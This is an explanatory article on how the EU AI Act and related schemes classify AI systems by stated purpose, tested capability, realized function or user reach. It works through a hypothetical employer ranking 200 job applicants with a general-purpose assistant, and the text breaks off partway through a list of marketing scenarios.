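# Intended purpose versus realized function in classifying AI systems

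## What can the classification of an AI system rest on?

In AI regulation, classification means sorting AI systems into groups that carry different duties. The best-known scheme, the European Union's AI Act of 2024, bans a few uses of AI, imposes heavy duties for a class of "high-risk" systems, and imposes none for most others. The companies that build the most advanced models have their own schemes, which require tighter security for models that do well enough on certain tests. Schemes sort systems by different kinds of facts. Some use a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its maker states for it. Others use its realized function, meaning what people actually do with it and how it affects them. Schemes can also use tests of ability or the number of users.

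A single set of duties would not suit every AI system, because rules strict enough for software that screens people at a border would overburden the maker of a spelling checker. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, describe the Act as the result of two balancing steps. Legislators first weighed the harm a system could do to health, safety and fundamental rights against the purpose it serves. They then weighed the risk that rules would remove against the burden they would place on companies and authorities, and left systems unregulated where the burden was larger. When the European Commission, the EU's executive body, was preparing the proposal, an estimated 85% of AI systems fell into this unregulated group.

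It is hard to classify AI systems directly by risk. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but Gasiola and colleagues point out that the Commission has presented no specific method for calculating it. A rule therefore needs a trigger, a fact that stands in for risk and puts a system in a class once someone establishes it. Regulators applying the Act, for example, presume "systemic risk" in any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The operation count is the trigger for the systemic-risk class, which carries its own duties. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of such rules, calls this the "threshold-as-trigger" pattern.

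Because a lower class means fewer duties, companies have a reason to influence the fact that determines the class. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". It therefore matters who produces the evidence for that fact and when, and who can contest it.

### Models, systems and the people responsible for them

An AI model is the trained core of a product and needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. A general-purpose AI model can do many distinct tasks competently, and developers can build it into many products. A chat assistant that runs on such a model is a general-purpose AI system. The AI Act sets separate duties for models and systems, so the same company may have to classify both.

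The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's definitions in full, and two roles recur in them. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal and non-professional purposes. A hospital that runs software to sort emergency patients is therefore a deployer, while the exception covers a patient who asks a chatbot about a rash at home.

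An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using outside tools, with limited human oversight. In one example from *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine as an experiment. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and managed the inventory, but lost money, partly because it sold novelty metal cubes below cost. "Agent" is not a legal category in the EU. The Commission holds that the definitions of model and system already cover agents, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones.

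### The employer and the 200 applicants

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose assistant to businesses, and its contract terms forbid customers to use it for hiring decisions. An employer with one vacancy receives 200 applications, pastes them into the assistant, asks for a ranking and interviews the top 20. The software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The other 180 applicants receive rejections and don't know how the employer drew up the list.

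If the employer had bought a product that its maker sold for screening candidates, the class would be fairly easy to settle, because employment is one of the sensitive areas on the Act's high-risk list, though the EU has put off the duties for that list until December 2027. For a general assistant, the class depends on which fact the rule uses to classify systems.

### Four possible bases

**Stated purpose.** Under the AI Act, the evidence of a system's intended purpose is the provider's own instructions for use, sales material and statements, and technical documentation. The test's main attraction is that these can all exist before the first sale, so a company can learn its duties while it is still free to redesign the product. The Act also defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so an assistant that ranks candidates badly is not performing badly under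 the Act if ranking candidates lies outside its purpose.

Anyone who disputes a stated purpose has to argue mostly from the provider's own documents. Sometimes these are enough, as when a company's terms forbid use in hiring but its advertisements promise faster shortlists. Often, though, the dispute will be over how broadly to read the wording. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes a tender for face recognition at two airports, in which one vendor offers two equally accurate systems and charges far more for the faster one. The officials take "intended purpose" to include the conditions of use, and conclude that the systems are the same because passengers are standing in a queue anyway. The vendor insists that they differ, even though both sides have the full documentation. Ferrario proposes that providers report intended purpose more precisely,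 in testable terms.

A classification can rest on **tested capability**, meaning what a model can do when tested, however its customers use it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework with capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. The developer usually runs the tests or pays for them, so most of the evidence comes from the developer. The evidence can also come late, because people often learn of a capability only after training, or even after release, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions to govern AI. Governments have therefore fallen back on the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can estimate before training starts.

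Outsiders can in principle repeat a capability test, which makes this evidence easier to challenge than most, but in practice they need the developer's permission. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report on how the state should regulate advanced models, notes that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research under threat of a ban or legal action. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection for this research.

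Capability tests also have little to do with the employer, because their thresholds concern dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or hacking, not sorting CVs. The computation-based rules that *Beyond Training* covers all concern training. None attaches a duty to inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests, which includes ranking the 200 applicants.

Evidence of realized function can exist only once people are using the system. When an employer uses a system to rank job applicants, the provider may hold the prompt and the ranking, if it keeps such records, while the employer holds the applications, the interview list and the name of the person hired. To the provider, a request to rank 200 CVs looks much the same whether the employer is filling a post or training its recruiters on old files. The employer knows which it was but has little reason to tell anyone. Public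 information is also limited. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 developers on how much they disclose, and according to the California report, they scored lowest on the effects of their models after release, averaging 15%.

Realized function includes effects on people, and at least one test in the AI Act depends on such effects. Gasiola and colleagues point to the ban on systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities, which applies where the system "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm. An assessor has to estimate that likelihood from the concrete case. The people affected can also be unable to see the effects. Suppose half of the 200 applicants are over 45, and only 3 of the 20 interviews go to that half. The interview rate is 3% for the older applicants and 17% for the younger ones, but a rejected applicant sees only one rejection. Applicants may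 complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, but they would first have to suspect a problem.

**Reach.** The number of users is the simplest of these facts. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, a service with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU can fall into the class with the strictest rules. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission put OpenAI's ChatGPT in that class, the first time it had done so with an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI supplied the evidence by declaring 159.1 million users (PPC Land, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

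In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, nearly three times the threshold, but the designation came about ten months later. The open question was whether a service that writes an answer instead of listing links is a "search engine". Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it is, on a functional reading of the law. So even applying a rule with a numerical threshold required a judgement about what the service does.

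### One product, four answers

| Basis | Who supplies the evidence | When it exists | Who can contest it | Result for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | The provider | Before the first sale | Authorities and buyers, mostly from the provider's own documents | Not a hiring tool, because the terms forbid it |
| Tested capability | The developer, sometimes outside testers | After training, sometimes after release | Researchers with access to the model | Depends on the model; the ranking makes no difference |
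| Realized function | The provider and the employer, each in part | After use | Applicants and authorities, if they find out | A hiring tool |
| Reach | The provider | Once the service has grown | Regulators, often over the type of service | Depends on total users; this employer barely changes the count |

The results of the four tests can change independently. If a small firm sells a similar assistant, built on an older model, to 50,000 people, the capability and reach results change, but the 200 applicants get the same treatment. If the provider deletes the ban from its terms and starts to advertise the assistant to recruiters, only the stated purpose changes. If the employer was only rehearsing with invented applicants, the realized function is different, although the product, its terms and its number of users stay the same. Only the realized function test depends on what happened to the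 applicants, and, unlike the others, it requires evidence that nobody has in advance.

Philosophers also disagree about where the function of the things people make comes from. For Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, a function depends on a use plan, a series of actions towards a goal that designers work out and communicate to users. Proper use follows a socially accepted plan, typically one from an acknowledged designer, so a screwdriver is not a paint-can opener even though people occasionally open cans with one. For Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, a thing's function is whatever capacity of it helps to explain what a larger system can do, which requires no designer. Cummins imagines a stone that fell onto a mosaic in a ruined building and happens to work as a sundial. Local people have told the time by it for centuries, and Cummins accepts that as its function. In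 the hiring case, the provider's plan gives the assistant no hiring function, but an account of how the employer fills a vacancy does, because the ranking explains who got an interview. Both descriptions are true, so a legislator has to decide which fact should create legal duties, and closer study of the assistant will not settle that. A law based on use would also have to specify how much use is enough. Aspirin was a painkiller and is now also a blood thinner, because people designed and communicated a second plan for it and manufacturers market it for both. Cummins, too, writes of *standard* use conferring a function. One employer using the assistant to fill one vacancy may be closer to someone opening a paint can with a screwdriver.

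## How does the EU AI Act turn a provider's stated purpose into a legal class?

Under the EU AI Act, a system's class depends mostly on what its provider intends it for, and how customers use it matters only at a few points. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use", as recorded in the provider's own documents. If a provider's engineers privately expect customers to rank job applicants with their assistant, that expectation has no legal weight until it appears in one of those documents.

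Article 3(12) does not mention contract terms, so it leaves unclear whether a ban on using an assistant for hiring counts if the ban is in those terms. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission also counts contracts, terms of service and usage policies as evidence of intended purpose, and expects providers to describe any limits on use consistently across all their materials. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

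### Why the class comes before the use

Intended purpose comes from EU product-safety law. Since the late 1980s the EU has required makers of toys, machines and many other products to show that a product is safe and attach the CE mark before selling it. Because safety depends on how a product is used, the maker first has to state what it is for. The EU's 1993 directive on medical devices defined intended purpose by the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional material, and Article 3(12) of the AI Act follows that wording closely. The Act also adopted the CE mark and the conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.

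This origin explains the timing of the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission, the provider of a high-risk system must comply before putting the system on the market. Compliance includes a risk management system, data quality checks, logging, human oversight and an entry in an EU database. A company can't do this work in advance if the system's class depends on what customers do later. Under a rule based purely on use, a company could learn in March that it should have checked its training data the previous summer.

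The drawback is that the class depends on a forecast the provider writes. The draft guidelines describe classification as the provider's own assessment, which market surveillance authorities supervise.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6 has two routes to high-risk classification, one through existing product law and the other through a list of uses (European Commission, *Article 6*).

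The product route starts from Annex I, a list of EU laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, its provider must intend it as a safety component of a product covered by these laws, or the system must itself be such a product. Second, the product law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. A system that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger would be a safety component.

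The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that solely assist users, save time or improve performance do not qualify, so a system that shortens waits by predicting when people will call the lift would not normally count. If its failure would endanger passengers, however, it is a safety component whatever its stated purpose. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft guidelines treat this definition as independent of other laws, so a lift maker cannot avoid it by citing a narrower definition in the law on lifts.

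The assistant in the hiring case is neither a regulated product nor a part of one. Its class therefore depends on Annex III, which lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its provider intends it for one of those uses. The employment entry covers placing targeted job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates, and Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, includes CV screening.

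The European Commission's *Employment* page has an example very similar to the case of the 200 applicants. A tool compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters scores or a "top 5 candidates" list. The recruiters can override it, but the Commission still classes the tool as high-risk because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. A tool that helps a candidate tailor a CV to a vacancy is outside the employment entry because the candidate controls it and the employer never sees it. A general assistant can do both jobs with the same model and interface.

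If a company sells a ranking tool to recruiters, the tool is high-risk from its first sale. A general assistant whose provider bans its use in hiring is not high-risk, as long as the authorities accept that the ban reflects the assistant's real purpose. Under the draft guidelines, the ban does not have this effect if the provider's other materials contradict it.

### Exemptions, and the exception for profiling

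A system whose purpose is on the list can still escape the class. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The provider has to show that at least one of four conditions holds:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task. The Commission's examples include checking a lawyer's bar membership against the official register and scheduling interviews.
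- It improves the result of something a person has already finished, such as the language of a completed document.
- It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them. An audit of old hiring decisions that uses anonymised data would qualify.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment. The Commission cites this condition for a tool that organises CVs into a searchable database, though it describes the same tool as performing a narrow procedural task, so the line between the two is not sharp.

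These conditions concern what the provider intends the system to do, but the Commission's examples also consider how people are likely to behave. In one example, a background-check tool labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. A person formally reviews every file, but the Commission expects employers to drop or postpone applicants labelled high risk before anyone reads their files. It therefore treats the tool as materially influencing the outcome. This is a judgement about realized function, which the provider has to make before any employer has used the tool.

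A listed system that "performs profiling" is always high-risk, so none of the four exemptions applies to it. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, for example to predict their performance at work. The rule depends on what the system does, so a provider can't avoid it by describing the product as a preparatory aid. A tool that ranks 200 applicants by suitability evaluates each of them, so it would almost certainly be high-risk. If the employer asked only for a table of names and phone numbers, an exemption would be much easier to defend.

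A provider that relies on an exemption from the high-risk class must write down its reasoning before launch, register the system in the EU database and give the reasoning to a national authority on request. The 2026 amendment kept these duties but shortened the public database entry. The entry still names the condition the provider relies on, but it no longer has to include a short summary of why the system is not high-risk or a list of the countries where it is sold. An outsider who doubts an exemption therefore has to persuade an authority to request the provider's reasoning.

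Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority that has good reason to doubt a provider's exemption evaluates the system and, if it finds the system to be high-risk, orders the provider to bring it into compliance by a deadline. A provider that misclassified a system to avoid the requirements faces a fine. But this procedure covers only systems that providers exempted under Article 6(3). The assistant's provider never claimed an exemption, because it says hiring was never part of the purpose. It has therefore not documented its reasoning or registered the system in the database, and an authority would first have to argue that the provider's own documents show a different purpose.

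An applicant may also not know where to take a complaint. If the company behind the assistant also developed the underlying model, the 2026 amendment gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive power to supervise the company, while the national authority still supervises the employer. A national authority that suspects the company of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

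### What foreseeable misuse adds

The Act borrowed a second concept from product law, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", to deal with customers who ignore the instructions. The term appears in the 2006 machinery directive. The AI Act applies it to use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems; the part about interaction is new. In its draft guidelines, the Commission stresses that such misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose.

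If a system is already high-risk, Article 9 requires its provider to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of the intended use, and Article 13 requires the instructions to warn deployers about such misuse. Suppose the maker of a dedicated ranking tool tells recruiters to read all 200 applications. It can easily foresee that many will stop after the top 20, so it has to assess that risk and reduce it, perhaps by showing the applications in random order until someone has opened each one.

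Foreseeing misuse does not create the same duty when a system is outside the high-risk class. The assistant's provider plainly foresaw that customers would use it for hiring, since it wrote a clause against it. But that clause keeps the assistant out of the class, and Article 9 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so this provider does not have to study the misuse as a company selling a hiring product would. One of the Act's bans goes further and covers foreseeable results. Since 2 December 2026, providers may not market systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless they have adequate safeguards.

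### When the employer becomes the provider

When a customer changes a system's purpose, the Act's main response is to move the provider's duties to that customer. The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes the 2026 changes, lists three ways a deployer or another third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The first two are putting its own name on a system that is already high-risk and substantially modifying such a system, neither of which happened in the hiring case. The third is to "modify the intended purpose" of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, and the text expressly includes general-purpose systems.

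It is unclear whether the employer has changed the system's intended purpose. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider's documents contain, and pasting 200 CVs into a chat window doesn't change those documents. The Act also has a separate term for use against the instructions, and that distinction would disappear if every misuse modified the purpose. But Article 25 explicitly covers deployers and general-purpose systems, and it would have little effect if a deployer could change a purpose only by rewriting the provider's documents. The Act also recognises that a company can put a system into service purely for its own use, in which case the company's own plans for the system determine its intended purpose.

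A plausible dividing line is whether the employer has adopted a purpose of its own. A written HR procedure that tells staff to shortlist every vacancy with the assistant looks like a new intended purpose, while one recruiter trying it once against company policy looks more like misuse. The draft guidelines warn deployers that they may take on provider duties, but do not settle where the line falls. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

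If the employer does become the provider, it takes on the duties of Article 16. It needs a risk management system, technical documentation, a quality management system, a conformity assessment, a CE mark and an entry in the database. For employment systems the conformity assessment is internal, so the employer would assess its own compliance. It would also be the deployer, so Article 26 would require it to arrange human oversight and tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. This is a lot of work for one vacancy, and the employer can't do all of it. It can test whether the assistant ranks older applicants lower, but it has no way to document the data that someone else used to train the model.

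Article 25(2) therefore requires the original provider, which is no longer the provider of that specific system, to cooperate closely with the new one. The duty predates the 2026 amendment, which specified its minimum content. Where relevant, the original provider has to hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. The amendment also made breaches of Article 25(2) subject to fines. For a large company, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

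The duty to cooperate does not apply if the original provider "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A contract that forbids hiring probably meets this condition, though a cautious provider would add a general sentence about high-risk uses. The exception applies even if the provider does not enforce its ban or has records of hundreds of customers ignoring it. One sentence in the terms can therefore keep the assistant out of the high-risk class and also free its provider from helping an employer who moves it into that class by using it for hiring.

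Read literally, the exception cancels all of paragraph 2, including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role. More likely, it cancels only the duties to cooperate and hand over documents, since the rest of the exception mentions nothing else and it would be odd if a company remained a provider because it had forbidden a use. Article 25(4) may still require a company that forbade the use to help. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with any company that supplies an AI system or model used in it, covering the information and technical access the provider needs, and it has no exception for suppliers that forbade the use. An employer could try to rely on Article 25(4), but a supplier that bans use in hiring would have good reason to close the account instead.

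The outcomes for the 200 applicants differ sharply with the facts:

| Facts | Class | Software company's duties | Employer's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company sells a tool for ranking applicants | High-risk from the first sale | All provider duties | Deployer duties, including notice to applicants |
| The terms forbid hiring, and the employer's use counts as a new purpose | High-risk in the employer's hands | Probably none | All provider and deployer duties, probably without the company's help |
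| The terms forbid hiring, and the employer's use counts only as misuse | Not high-risk | None from the high-risk rules | None from the high-risk rules |
| The company excluded nothing, and the employer's use counts as a new purpose | High-risk in the employer's hands, if the assistant was not already high-risk | Cooperation, documents and access | All provider and deployer duties, with the company's help |

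In the third case, applicants have no right under the high-risk rules even to learn that software ranked them. The second case protects them better in principle, but only if the employer recognises its new role and carries out duties it may not be able to fulfil. An employer that broke its contract to save a few hours of reading is unlikely to carry out a conformity assessment on its own initiative.

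### When the duties begin

These duties do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The 2026 amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because there were not enough technical standards telling providers how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, by October 2026. The Commission's guidelines on classification were also late. They were due by 2 February 2026 and came out as a draft in May.

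Under Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before they take effect only if its design later changes significantly. The amending act clarifies that one lawful sale before that date exempts the whole product line. A company that sells its first copy of a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 can keep selling it to new customers for years without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

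It is hard to say how Article 111(2) applies to an assistant that a company launched in 2026 and an employer starts using for hiring in 2028. Changing a product's purpose does not change its design, so the employer could claim the article's protection. But the article protects high-risk systems that were already on the market, and the assistant was not high-risk in 2026. The question may not matter in practice, because companies often replace the model behind an assistant several times a year, and a new model could well count as a significant change in design, which would end the protection.

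## Does a stated purpose mean anything for a general-purpose system?

The AI Act's definition of intended purpose suits a product with one task, such as a tool for ranking job applicants. A general assistant can be used for many tasks, and its provider may not have specified any context or conditions of use.

Lawyers can draw opposite conclusions from this. One is that the assistant has no intended purpose in the Act's sense, so it isn't high-risk even if many employers use it to rank applicants. The other is that a company offering a product for every use intends every use, so the assistant's purpose includes hiring, exam grading, credit scoring and asylum decisions from the first sale, and the provider has to test and document it for each of them. Providers have reason to prefer a compromise in which the assistant is intended for everything except the uses its terms of service forbid. Adding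 a prohibition costs them nothing, and they still collect subscription fees from recruiters who ignore it.

DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) argues that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot defines its intended purpose by determining its specific use. Users do decide how they use these tools, but the Act bases intended purpose on the provider's documents, which users don't write.

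### How the gap arose

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI. According to the European Parliament's research service, the proposal sorted AI by level of risk, and the Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, later added the chapter on general-purpose models. The Council first tried to exclude general-purpose systems. Under its November 2021 draft, such a system did not fall under the Act just because it was sold, and whoever gave it a regulated purpose became the provider.

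A year later the Council took nearly the opposite position. Its agreed text of 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, extended the high-risk requirements, in a form the Commission would adapt later, to any general-purpose system that customers might use for a high-risk purpose. A provider could avoid these requirements by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions or accompanying information. The provider had to make this exclusion in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think customers might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse also had to take proportionate measures to stop it.

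The software company in the hiring case would have struggled to meet these conditions. It prohibited use in hiring because it expected customers to try it, so it already had reason to expect misuse. A strict reading of the good-faith rule would have defeated the exclusion for almost any popular assistant. The duty to act on known misuse was more practical. If the company's records showed hundreds of customers ranking applicants, it would have had to do more than leave the clause in place.

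Academic critics argued in 2023 that the Act suited these systems poorly. Claire Boine and David Rolnick, in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, compared regulating them under the Act to fitting a square peg into a round hole, since the Act relied on a purpose that general-purpose systems lack. Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer, in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, objected to the Council's solution. They argued that a large model has so many possible uses that its developer would have to manage risks for a long list of hypothetical applications, at a cost that would favour the biggest companies. They wanted the high-risk duties to apply to concrete high-risk applications instead, with some basic standards for all large models and a duty to share information along the supply chain.

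Industry made a similar case for different reasons. CCIA Europe (2023), a technology trade association, praised the original proposal for regulating high-risk uses rather than the underlying technology, and complained that the Council and the Parliament had departed from that approach. The Parliament's version, adopted in June 2023, imposed duties on the developers of "foundation models" regardless of how customers used them.

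The final Act has separate rules for general-purpose *models*. Their developers must document them and give information to companies that build on them, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. None of these duties depends on what a particular customer does. But the Act dropped the Council's special rules for general-purpose *systems*, so a chat assistant is again classified by its intended purpose. Article 25 keeps part of the old exclusion, since a provider that has "clearly specified" that its system is not to become high-risk need not help a customer who makes it so, but it omits the good-faith condition and the duty to act on known misuse.

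The separate track does not exempt assistants from the high-risk rules. Article 75, as adopted in 2024, told national authorities to work with the Commission's AI Office when they suspect that a general-purpose system breaches the Act and deployers can use it directly for a high-risk purpose. Article 25 mentions general-purpose systems that are not high-risk. Legislators evidently expected some assistants to be high-risk and others not, but did not write a rule for telling them apart.

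### Paragraphs 11 to 13 of the draft guidelines

Under paragraph 11 of the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, a provider should describe unambiguously what its system does and what it is for. If the system is meant for many contexts, the description should cover them. The provider of an AI assistant therefore can't gain much by describing its purpose vaguely.

Paragraph 12 sets out what happens if it does. An authority would start with everything the provider has published or agreed about the system, from the technical documentation to the advertisements, and ask whether these materials present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions". If so, it would ask whether they "consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses". If they do not, the European Commission treats the intended purpose as including high-risk uses, which makes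 the system high-risk.

Arthur Cox notes that the provider assesses the intended use before release, and that the draft does not require actual use for a system to be high-risk. A broadly advertised assistant could therefore be a high-risk hiring system even if no employer had used it for hiring.

Most of the argument has been about the next sentence of paragraph 12, where the Commission adds that this will be the case "in particular" where the high-risk uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do. It is unclear whether "in particular" introduces a further condition or only the clearest case. If it is a condition, it protects products with limited abilities. A translation app that its maker advertises "for every business" could translate a CV, but if it cannot compare two applicants, nobody could reasonably expect an employer to rank 200 people with it. A modern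 chat assistant always meets the condition, because it can easily rank CVs and employers are well known to want this.

Paragraph 12 uses foreseeability to bring uses inside the intended purpose, while another rule places reasonably foreseeable *misuse* outside it. The two rules are consistent if the provider's own limits separate use from misuse. When a provider offers an assistant for any task, ranking applicants is one of the foreseeable uses it invited. When a provider clearly excludes hiring, the same ranking by the same employer is misuse and does not change the system's class, even if it was foreseeable.

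Under paragraph 12, a sentence in the terms that excludes high-risk uses is also insufficient where the provider's "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" in effect promotes them. The legal basis for this is fairly strong, because Article 3(12) names promotional material alongside instructions for use and gives neither priority. If the terms forbid hiring and the sales page shows a recruiter with a shortlist, the Commission resolves the conflict against the provider. Limits must be clear, concrete and coherent "across all materials". An exclusion of "any high-risk use under EU law" might not be concrete enough, since few customers know what the Act's list contains.

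Under paragraph 13, the provider makes this assessment. A new marketing slogan may change the product's legal class, and the company itself has to notice when that happens.

Under this rule, a provider that wants to stay out of the high-risk class now has to give up advertising to recruiters, lenders, and schools that want help with grading. The provider of a famous assistant may still lose little business, because customers already know what the assistant can do. The provider's records of how customers use the product also don't directly affect the classification. A company whose materials consistently exclude high-risk uses satisfies paragraph 12 as written even if thousands of customers ignore the exclusion, whereas the Council's 2022 text would have required the company to act.

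### Has the Commission created a capability test?

Several readers concluded from paragraph 12 that general assistants are now high-risk unless their providers take steps to avoid it. Two days after publication, Smith (2026) wrote in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* that the passage changes what some people had assumed about general-purpose assistants. DLA Piper describes the effect as a presumption and expects it to be hard to rebut. Many providers advertise their general products for human resources, recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions, all of which overlap with the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the firm doubts that excluding such uses in the terms would be enough to avoid the classification.

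The strongest opposition has come from BSA, a trade association for business software companies. In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), submitted in July, BSA complains that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together eliminate the category of general-purpose systems. It wants authorities to consider contract terms and acceptable-use policies, and asks for examples of sufficient limits. It also proposes that any customer who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use should count as having modified its purpose, and so become the provider, since the original company may be unable to see or control that use.

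BSA sharpened its argument in September. According to its *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), the Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider prevents every foreseeable high-risk use. BSA argues that this is technically impossible because such a system can inherently serve many purposes, so the rule "converts the Act's intended-purpose test into a capability test". It asks the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses.

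The draft's wording does not go as far as this account suggests. Paragraph 12 concerns how the provider presents the system. It asks the provider to describe limits, but does not require the provider to make a high-risk use technically impossible. The deletion would not achieve what BSA wants either, because the previous sentence would still make a broadly presented system high-risk when its provider excludes nothing. The deletion would also remove the draft's only reference to whether the high-risk use is feasible, which currently helps providers of weaker products.

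The association has a better point about the legal text. Article 3(12) covers the use a provider has *specified*, including its specific context. A slogan such as "for every task" specifies nothing, so the Commission deems a purpose to exist, a step the Act does not mention. A court could find that the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, cannot add this step. It could also find that a company that invites every use has specified every use. The second reading at least makes sense of Article 75, which assumes that some general-purpose systems must meet the high-risk requirements.

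The Substack writer abeldantas, a member of the AI Act Advisory Forum, defends the paragraph in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*. The Forum has about 180 members and advises the Commission. The post argues that the industry is attacking a straw man, because a general system becomes high-risk when its provider presents it as able to do anything and does not genuinely exclude the high-risk uses, and ability alone is not enough. Providers can comply for the high-risk uses, treat the whole product as high-risk, or build a version that excludes those uses. If they think a listed use is harmless, they can ask the Commission to change the list. The post argues that they should not be able to sell an unrestricted assistant and skip the duties.

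Providers can constrain their models, abeldantas argues, because they already train chatbots to refuse requests for help with bombs and biological weapons. This approach would work less well for CVs, since many people have good reasons to ask a chatbot about them and hardly anyone has a good reason to ask for a weapon recipe. An applicant may compare two drafts, and a recruiter may practise on old files. A refusal strict enough to stop the employer would block these people too, and the employer could get around a lenient one by slightly rewording the prompt. Providers could still refuse the plainest requests to rank named applicants, which would stop some casual use.

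The blogger also asks for more than the draft requires. To "genuinely" fence off a use suggests a technical barrier, while the draft's paragraph is about describing limits. The law firm William Fry similarly warns in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that contractual carve-outs need "coherent operational substance". If the Commission wants providers to enforce their limits, it will have to say so in the final version.

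Many small software companies build narrow products on other companies' models. A firm might sell an app that only rewrites job adverts, for example, using a model that could also rank applicants. In *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), ACT, a trade association for small software companies, asks the Commission to confirm that such an app's class depends on its own stated purpose and not on the theoretical abilities of the underlying model. ACT accepts the requirement in paragraph 12 for clear, concrete and coherent limits, and asks for practical guidance on documenting them. Its requests are compatible with the draft, which suggests that the dispute is mainly about companies that want to market their systems for a broad range of uses.

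CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* summarises a submission from the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights organisation that considered the draft from the perspective of the people AI systems assess. The organisation notes that general-purpose models may become high-risk in deployment even if the original provider did not intend it, and asks the Commission to specify when a deployer that changes the purpose takes on the provider's duties. It also objects to examples in which human oversight seems to remove a system from the high-risk class, because people who formally make the decision often rely too heavily on the machine's output. A recruiter who glances at the ranking before inviting the top 20 would do little to protect the 200 applicants.

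CDT Europe also opposes leaving out systems based on linear or logistic regression, simple statistical methods for predicting a number or a yes-or-no outcome. An employer could rank applicants with one of these as easily as with a chatbot, and rejected applicants would be no better off.

### One assistant, three marketing campaigns

Suppose that the software company could sell its assistant in any of three ways:

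- **Everything:** The company advertises "one assistant for every team and every task" and excludes nothing.
- **Mixed message:** The company uses the same slogan, and its website shows a manager getting a shortlist of applicants in two minutes. The terms of service forbid use in hiring.
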